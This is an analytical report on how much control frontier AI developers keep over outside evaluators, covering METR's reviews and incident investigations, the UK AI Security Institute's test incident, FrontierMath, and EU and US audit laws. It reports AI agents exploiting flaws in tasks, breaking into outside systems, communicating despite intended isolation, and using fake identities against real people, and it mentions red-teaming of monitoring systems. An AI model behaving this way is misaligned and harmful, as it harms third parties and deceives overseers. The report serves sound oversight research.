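Employees also need to feel free to speak with evaluators. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, and a promise of access to source code would not make up for that.

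Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and that is a fair description. Such work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the company should not count it as an independent check.

### Guidance on methods and timing

OpenAI's playbook on test design, published in May 2026, focuses mainly on the "harness", the software around a model that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. Whether a model completes a long task can depend on the quality of its harness. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to state which claim they are testing, what harness and budget they used, and how they checked for misleading results.

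METR estimates a model's capability from how long humans take to do the tasks it can complete. Its initial estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. When people reviewed the successful attempts, they found that the model had sometimes exploited flaws in the tasks instead of doing the work. Without those attempts, the estimate fell to about six hours. Evaluators need time to make such corrections, and the developer usually decides how much time they get.

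The playbook affects how much power the commissioner has over evaluation criteria. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because a stripped-down interface can hide what a model can do. This is good scientific advice, and it may make the models look more dangerous, so it is not an obvious attempt to obtain lenient reports. OpenAI's interests are less clear when it suggests Codex as a common harness for comparing different companies' models, since Codex may suit OpenAI's models best. The playbook does not cover payment or the right to publish.

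The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) reveals more about what developers expect to control. It describes three uses for outside assessors. In "confirmation", they check the developer's tests and reasoning. In "robustness" work, they apply their own methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. In "supplementation", they add expertise to the developer's team.

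Confirmation gives the evaluator the least freedom to choose criteria, because the developer has already decided what to measure and how. It also carries the risk that Moore and colleagues saw in auditors who ratify a client's accounts. Robustness work avoids this problem by letting assessors start from their own methods. But the developer still chooses the kind of assessment, and the Frontier Model Forum advises members to bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results.

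Tests of an unfinished model may reveal little about the version the public receives, and a model far below a dangerous level of capability may need only a light check, so there are good reasons to time evaluations carefully. But the developer then uses its own risk assessment to decide how much scrutiny to accept, and an outsider might want to challenge that assessment.

The table compares the powers that each arrangement leaves with the developer.

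| Power | AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | OpenAI's embedded assessments | Frontier Model Forum report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | Developer decides whom to invite | OpenAI, which often approves individuals too | Developer |
| Paying | Developer may pay, with disclosure | No separate published protocol | Left for future work |
| Setting the criteria | Evaluator chooses the methods | Agreed scope, with some freedom within it | Depends on the type of assessment the developer wants |
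| Granting access | Developer, but the evaluator reports any gaps | OpenAI, with several grounds for refusal | Developer, which provides the minimum necessary |
| Correcting drafts | Developer identifies confidential material | OpenAI may request redactions | No detailed procedure |
| Controlling publication | Evaluator | Assessors publish, with limits on employees' statements in Apollo's case | Rules for sharing findings left for future work |

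AEF-1 reduces the developer's control most over the writing of the report and least over the evaluator's access. A company that accepts every clause on drafting and redaction can still decide what the evaluator sees and for how long.

### Developers' reasons for control

Security is the strongest reason to limit evaluators' access. A stolen model could be copied and used without safeguards, and every outsider with deep access adds some risk. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should show they can protect sensitive information before they receive it. Evaluators largely accept this. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, uses animal codenames for unreleased models, and trains new staff with mock questioning. It also records security lapses and near-misses, restricts which devices can connect to its systems, and has a certificate from an outside examination of its security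 controls.

Such precautions answer one objection to giving evaluators any access, but some objections to giving them more access remain. A company may trust METR's staff and still not want its whole codebase on another organisation's computers. On-site work is a sensible compromise if the evaluators can keep private notes. Charnock and colleagues accept rules on storing and deleting notes, but warn that the developer can undermine the assessment's independence if it has too much control over an evaluator's records.

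Confidentiality also limits what the public can learn about evaluations. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and it may keep a developer's identity secret even within the organisation. When no report appears, readers therefore cannot tell whether an evaluation went unpublished or never took place. An evaluator could reduce this problem by having the developer agree in advance that the existence and scope of the work will become public, whatever the result.

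Trade secrets are harder to deal with. METR proposed in October 2026 that outsiders should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI has not gone that far. Its agreement with Apollo lets it withhold material on intellectual property grounds, though Apollo can report which questions it could not assess. This disclosure helps, but readers still have to take the developer's word that the withheld material was a genuine secret, unless someone independent can inspect it.

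Developers also want reports to be accurate. An outside team that spends a few months in a company may misread a log or mistake an abandoned experiment for a current one, and a false accusation could do serious damage. SecureBio sends its report to the developer before publication, which lets the company object without giving it the final word. It is also reasonable to delay publication while the developer fixes a fault if the report would show attackers how to exploit it. This is a weaker reason to delay a finding that managers ignored their own safety rules, because publishing it would not help attackers.

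Evaluators also keep some information from developers. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train a model to answer them, or the questions may leak into training data by accident. SecureBio keeps a separate set of tasks that it shares with nobody and checks whether models do worse on those than on its other tasks. It also reports only summary scores, so that developers can't improve a model's results task by task.

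A recent pilot suggests that testing need not expose those secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". If such methods work reliably, an evaluator could test a private model without revealing the questions or requiring the developer to hand over the model. An evaluator who needs to know why the company ignored a warning would still need documents and interviews.

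## Cases of outside evaluation at frontier AI developers

METR has published the terms of several of its recent evaluations, including some that cast doubt on its independence. Its reports, a British government test that went wrong and an older dispute over a mathematics benchmark show how much control developers kept over outside evaluations. Most of the evidence comes from the evaluators and developers themselves.

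### Four companies in one assessment

METR started the broadest of these evaluations. According to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR planned to judge the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of testing one model before release, and then combine the results in a public report on the industry. It was asking donors for about $5 million for this work in 2026.

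Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part in a pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's policy rules out fees from developers, so donors presumably paid for the staff. The result, published in May, was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The process had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them.
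2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not for approval.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected the risk to grow substantially within months. METR did not need the companies' approval for this conclusion. It calls that a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

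The companies controlled much of the evidence. They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions on risk. METR admits that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. A company could not change the verdict this way, but it could make it vaguer. For example, a customer choosing between suppliers learns little from a fault at an unnamed company.

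A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four that finished had started and then withdrawn. The option also gave each company a strong bargaining position, because METR could lose all of that company's private evidence if it pressed too hard.

METR says that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

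This is stronger evidence of access dependence than a general disclosure of conflicts, because METR describes decisions that the pressure changed. Some of those decisions are easy to defend, since any careful evaluator leaves out claims it can't support, and the companies might have refused to join without a way to opt out. Avoiding comparisons does more harm. Brundage and colleagues hoped that audits would let careful developers stand out from careless ones, which can't happen if readers can't tell them apart.

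METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments need clearer disclosure standards. METR tentatively planned to repeat the pilot in late 2026.

The report also drew on a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company trying to defeat the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. In October METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses. Developers can evidently tolerate considerable criticism when they want to fix a problem, which fits the Swiss survey, where evaluators felt less pressure when their task was to improve a programme.

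### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, and the next day it agreed with OpenAI to investigate this one. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

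METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. It had over a thousand transcripts of the agents' work, most of them extremely long, and needed the credits to have AI do much of the reading. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting METR use the models ten times as fast as on the first. Without this help, three people could not have examined so much material in six days.

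The arrangement also meant that the investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR warns that its AI assistants made errors, some of which it missed for some time, and that their biases probably influenced its own impressions. A second team using another developer's model on the same transcripts would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have objected to sending confidential data to a competitor.

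The parties agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's own proposal, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question is sensible, but a developer would also like it asked, because the answer might move some of the blame away from its models.

The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had said in a public talk that related misbehaviour began in May and that agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR's report therefore describes in detail what the agents did, but contains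 very little about how well OpenAI had managed them.

Access improved within this narrow scope as the work went on. For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their second draft that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. METR says it significantly expanded and revised its report as a result. OpenAI was free to decide how to respond to such concerns, and when SecureBio reported that it had too little time to test OpenAI's Astra model, it got no extra days.

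The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not take data directly from the company's systems or question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers could not access it either.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. METR reports no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

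OpenAI's comments also went beyond redactions, and in response METR made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct facts, but softening is hardest to detect in emphasis and tone. The changes may well have made the report fairer, but readers could only tell by comparing it with the earlier drafts.

METR adds that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. It still published the damaging findings that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had already acknowledged the incident publicly, so blocking the report would not have kept the incident quiet.

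METR acknowledged in its proposal that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Anthropic later agreed to something closer to a full investigation for four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic (2026) describes an initial period of eight weeks, which the parties can extend by mutual agreement. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it.

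Before that investigation began, Anthropic staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that their earlier search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. The company's first account had treated the incidents as mainly operational failures, but it withdrew part of that account after finding faults in the models' reasoning during a longer internal study. An outsider who had relied on the first account would have repeated the company's mistake.

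### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic initiated METR's 2025 review of its report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its models might act against people's intentions in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company wrote the report as practice for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

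Anthropic asked METR to comment on the argument and on whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. Anthropic had therefore chosen the claims and most of the evidence before METR began its review, which put METR in the role that the Frontier Model Forum describes as "confirmation". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) does not mention a fee, and METR's general policy would exclude one.

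METR worked on the review from 20 August to late October. It saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and some of the data behind Anthropic's tests. It also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability.

In one of its answers, Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a poorer guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR prompted the revision without running a test, by asking a precise question that the company had to answer in writing.

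The checks on the other answers were weaker. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, to see whether their accounts agreed. Anthropic asked its staff for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistency. METR could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model. It also could not publish the answers to its checklist, so readers have to trust its interpretation of them.

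METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought some of the reasoning was overconfident. Its published review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, and METR disclosed that an earlier version had listed six and 17. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, and a few of those in the published version were new. Such revision is appropriate if the review is meant to improve the report, but a reader who wants to know how careful Anthropic was before anyone checked would learn more from the original list.

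A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit the review to Anthropic before publication. Both sides understood informally that Anthropic would check the review to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. For its next review, METR (2026) published separate assessments of two versions of Anthropic's report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the two assessments differed. This let readers follow some of the changes.

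METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October 2026. The reviewers disclose that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because reviewers know about it while they write.

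By then Anthropic had announced different terms for the future. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), the company says it has begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing the redacted material.

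Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish, although the AEF-1 standard leaves that decision to the evaluator. SecureBio is in the lowest tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable.

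Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR's recent fundraising and reputation may have helped it hold out for better terms.

### A government test that went wrong

The UK AI Security Institute obtains developers' models through voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks as tests of hacking ability. It chose the tasks and ran them 122 times with seven models. As a trusted partner, it could also switch off safety filters that ordinary customers can't.

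On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the institute's systems. In 10 of the 122 runs, an AI agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused harm. It published its account on 4 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

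The institute was now judging its own conduct as well as the model's. It admitted that it had deliberately left internet access open, had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had set up some tasks wrongly, so they appeared to have no permitted solution. It had also been slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. These are substantial admissions for a public body to make within a week. In the same account, the institute called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", a judgement that should come from someone outside it. It intended to have METR review the incident independently and was still discussing the scope, but this meant it would choose its own evaluator, as developers do.

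In its first public response, Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, according to a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's own analysis, published on 23 October, was harsher about the model, calling its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny reports. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

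The institute published its second account on the same day. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even when, if asked, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent problems in other developers' models.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, although Kumari calls the two accounts a joint review. Agreement between separate studies is stronger evidence than a jointly negotiated text. But both studies started from the institute's transcripts, so they still had a good deal in common.

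According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute also disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were in a test. Anthropic had favoured the training explanation in its analysis of its own incidents. A developer would prefer that answer because it suggests that customers are safer too. The institute also had an interest, since a model's bad behaviour draws attention away from poor security in the test. Two accounts from bodies with different interests let readers see where the interpretation is in doubt, which a single agreed report might have concealed.

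The institute published embarrassing findings about two developers even though it depends on developers for access. This is encouraging, but the agents had left traces on a public website and contacted strangers, so staying silent would have been risky. How the institute handled a poor result from a test that stayed inside its own computers would be a better measure of its independence.

### Who could see the FrontierMath problems

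In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of original and very difficult mathematics problems. Most of the problems are unpublished so that models cannot learn the answers. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

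In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong, an online forum, that many people who had worked on the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Some might have declined to help a company improve or advertise its models. Critics also pointed out that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, which made its score harder to trust.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

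Outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept its verbal agreement, though nobody showed that it had broken it. A company can also benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example by learning which kinds of problem to prepare its models for. The separate set of hidden problems was a better safeguard than the agreement, because a model that had only learnt the known problems should do noticeably worse on the hidden ones.

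Epoch then explained publicly what OpenAI owned and could see, and arranged to withhold the solutions to some problems from OpenAI. Epoch now promises to disclose all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a client for developing FrontierMath in 2024–25, and in 2026 for an audit of the benchmark's data and work on a related set of open problems. Epoch says that before accepting a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

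Epoch's disclosure is still incomplete, because it gives the size of most large donations but not of its contracts with companies, and it may omit contracts worth less than $30,000. Readers therefore can't calculate how much it depends on OpenAI's money. The dependence is probably small now, since the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, to have more money if AI becomes more important. These investments give it a financial interest in the industry it measures, and rules about clients wouldn't remove that interest.

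### Money, access and abandoned evaluations

The table sets out the terms of the five main cases.

| Case | Who started it | Who paid | Who set the scope | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | METR | Presumably METR's donors | METR | Internal models and private information from four companies | METR, but companies could withhold private evidence or leave silently |
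| OpenAI investigation | METR and OpenAI, by agreement | METR, with about $400,000 of OpenAI credits | Both, with dates set by OpenAI | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | METR, with OpenAI able to redact private information |
| Anthropic review, 2025 | Anthropic | Presumably METR's donors | Anthropic | Unredacted report, written answers, one interview | METR, after a review by Anthropic |
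| UK institute's test | The institute | British government | The institute | Models with safety filters off | Each body published its own account |
| FrontierMath | Epoch and OpenAI | OpenAI | Epoch and OpenAI | OpenAI saw most problems and solutions | Contract delayed disclosure of OpenAI's role |

METR refused OpenAI's money but was still under pressure to keep good relations with the company. OpenAI did pay Epoch for FrontierMath, but most of the damage in that dispute came from the secrecy and from OpenAI's access to the answers. The payment would probably have caused much less trouble if Epoch had named its funder from the start and kept more of the problems to itself. None of the cases compares a paid evaluation with an unpaid one on the same terms, so they cannot show how much difference the fee itself makes.

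Outside evaluators' access is improving. METR conducted only one employee interview at Anthropic in 2025, and a year later it had six people working inside the company. However, the developer chose to grant each improvement and could decline to do so again. The UK institute had the most freedom to design its own test, but it still needed the companies to supply the models.

Much of what is known about pressure on these evaluators comes from METR's own footnotes and disclosure statements. Evaluators have an incentive to leave such details out, because one that doesn't mention its compromises will look more independent than one that lists them. Donors and journalists should be at least as suspicious of a report that omits the terms of the evaluation as of one that discloses compromises.

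Disclosures in a report don't help if the report is never published. A company in METR's pilot could leave without anyone saying so, Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, and evaluators in its lowest tier still need permission to publish. Suppose developers commission ten evaluations and four go badly. If they abandon two of those four and publish the other eight, 25% of the published reports will be unfavourable, although 40% of the evaluations went badly. Even if every published report is accurate, the public will underestimate how often evaluations go badly.

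Medical researchers faced a similar problem with unpublished drug trials, and many now have to register a trial before it starts. AI evaluators could likewise announce each engagement and its scope at the start. Some developers would refuse to take part if they could not leave quietly, so the public might get fewer evaluations but a fairer picture of them. A milder rule would have evaluators publish only how many assessments they began and how many they finished. For instance, if METR had reported that six companies started its pilot and four completed it, readers would have known to ask about the other two.

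## Laws and voluntary commitments on appointing AI auditors

A company in METR's pilot could withdraw without public notice because it had joined voluntarily. A law can make evaluation compulsory and specify who qualifies as an evaluator, who reads the report and the penalty for a breach. By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had all adopted rules on outside evaluation of frontier AI, and six companies had promised the White House that they would hire auditors. All of these rules let the developer choose the evaluator.

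### The European code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms large enough to affect society as a whole. Companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which its drafters call a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Independent experts drafted the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission says is relevant to only a small number of companies.

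Developers that sign must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, a developer can skip this evaluation only if its model is already proven to be comparably safe or if it cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The first exception saves effort when a new model barely differs from one that evaluators have already examined. Similarity is judged partly by benchmark performance, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The developer has to show that the models are similar, so its own tests help decide whether an outsider will test the new model. Two models with equal scores may also behave differently in situations that the benchmarks do not cover.

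The second exception is reasonable because there are so few evaluators, but their availability depends on what the developer offers. An evaluator that follows the AEF-1 standard may turn down a developer that offers too little time. If the developer could then proceed alone, it would benefit from offering poor terms. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees these models, could prevent this by asking to see the invitations and the evaluators' reasons for refusing.

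The institute's summary lists two qualifications for evaluators, relevant technical expertise and strict protocols on security and confidentiality. These help keep out incompetent evaluators and protect the developer's secrets, but do little to reduce an evaluator's hope of more work. The code is stronger on access. Under the code, developers should give evaluators access to, for example, the model's written reasoning, data on its internal activity, and the versions with the fewest safety measures. SecureBio has to negotiate for versions like these.

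Signatories report to the AI Office on each model, including what the external evaluators found, but the public may get only a summary. The code is voluntary, so the penalties come from the AI Act, under which the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company may refuse to sign the code and show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, although it signed the White House accord a year later.

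### Disclosure laws in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Its strictest duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved.

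A developer could apparently satisfy both duties by stating that it used no outside evaluators. The law does not define "third party" or require third parties to be independent, so a consultancy that earns most of its income from the developer would presumably count as one. The public sees the developer's summary of the assessment, and the evaluator has no right to publish its own.

SB 53 also makes a specific promise riskier than a vague one. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. A company that promises a month of outside testing before every major model release could be fined for rushing a launch, but it is hard to see how a company that promises to seek outside help where appropriate could break its promise. The maximum penalty per violation is small, at no more than 0.2% of annual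 revenue for even the smallest company in this group.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years. The unredacted text gives the state a record to check if it later suspects that a company hid an embarrassing fact.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The law does not list outside evaluators among these recipients, so an engineer who told an embedded assessor that her team had skipped a test would have a weaker claim to protection than one who told the attorney general.

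New York came closer to requiring an audit. As introduced, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, would have made large developers hire third-party auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law has no audit requirement, but accounts differ on when it was removed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed an annual independent audit in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the act, while MultiState reported that negotiators had left it out.

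According to the law firm, the developer would have hired its own auditor, who would still have had the usual incentive to please the client. But the developer would also have had to publish a redacted summary report and send it to the state's homeland security division, so it could not have quietly ended the process if it disliked the findings.

Hochul signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in March 2026 that follows California's law more closely, according to the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

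Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that New York added a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the act. The office could perhaps use that authority to demand more detail about outside evaluations, but a rule restoring a duty that lawmakers had dropped would probably lead to a legal challenge.

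### California's rules for the auditors themselves

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that regulate AI auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, despite the article's headline, and a developer that wants one may still choose and pay its auditor.

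Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework would probably qualify. A research group that tests a model for deception, without judging legal compliance, might not need to register.

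The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out what independence means in more detail than any of the other AI rules discussed here:

- The auditor must have no financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as one.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a safety system that it designed for the company.
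- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
- Nobody who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the company in the past 12 months may work on it.

Licensed accountants may follow their profession's standards on independence instead.

An earlier version would have barred an auditor from taking a job at the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an individual auditor can apply for one on the day the work ends. This is much weaker than the ban on such moves that Moore and colleagues wanted for financial auditors.

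The auditor gives its report to the company. The report must state the limits of the audit, including material gaps in evidence or access, which should make it harder to pass off a superficial check as a full one. But the law does not require the company to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor must keep its records for ten years, so investigators could examine them after an accident.

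Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The state's Government Operations Agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. Enforcement depends heavily on insiders, since a customer who never sees the auditor's report has no basis for a complaint. The law forbids auditors to silence or punish employees who speak up.

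SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, adds an optional higher status, "independent verification organization", for auditors that show expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the company being assessed may pay such an organisation at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The organisation must not depend on the company for its operations or management, and must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. These conditions are close to Apollo Research's own policy, and under both, an auditor still has an incentive to please the company to win future contracts.

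A designated organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, funding and governance, but the report need not include what it found at any particular company. Legislators could therefore learn from this report that an organisation relies on one developer for much of its income, but not whether its verdicts favoured that developer.

The law gives developers a reason to buy an audit. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat it as a mitigating factor. This makes a favourable report more valuable to the company, which may then be keener to find a lenient auditor. A critical report could help the other side in court,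 so some companies may prefer not to commission an audit.

An auditor that misrepresents its findings can lose its designation and, with it, the trust of its other clients. That risk could deter a large firm more than a small specialist, but SB 813 does not provide for back-checks, which would make either more likely to be caught.

Developers will also help write the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. It must also consult others "as appropriate" from a list that includes AI companies, consumer groups, unions and civil society organisations. The agency may therefore include people affected by AI, but it is not required to.

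Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to implement them faster. It must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the register during 2027. He also asked for expert advice, due by 16 November 2026, on much stronger measures. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists proposals to make frontier companies host a verification organisation on site and to have the safety documents they file with the state verified to standards such an organisation considers adequate. Either proposal would make an optional service mandatory. The developer would presumably still choose the organisation unless the state assigned it.

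California has made some AI audits compulsory. The day after Newsom signed the auditor laws, he approved SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026). However, the state does not require audits of companies whose models might help to attack a power station.

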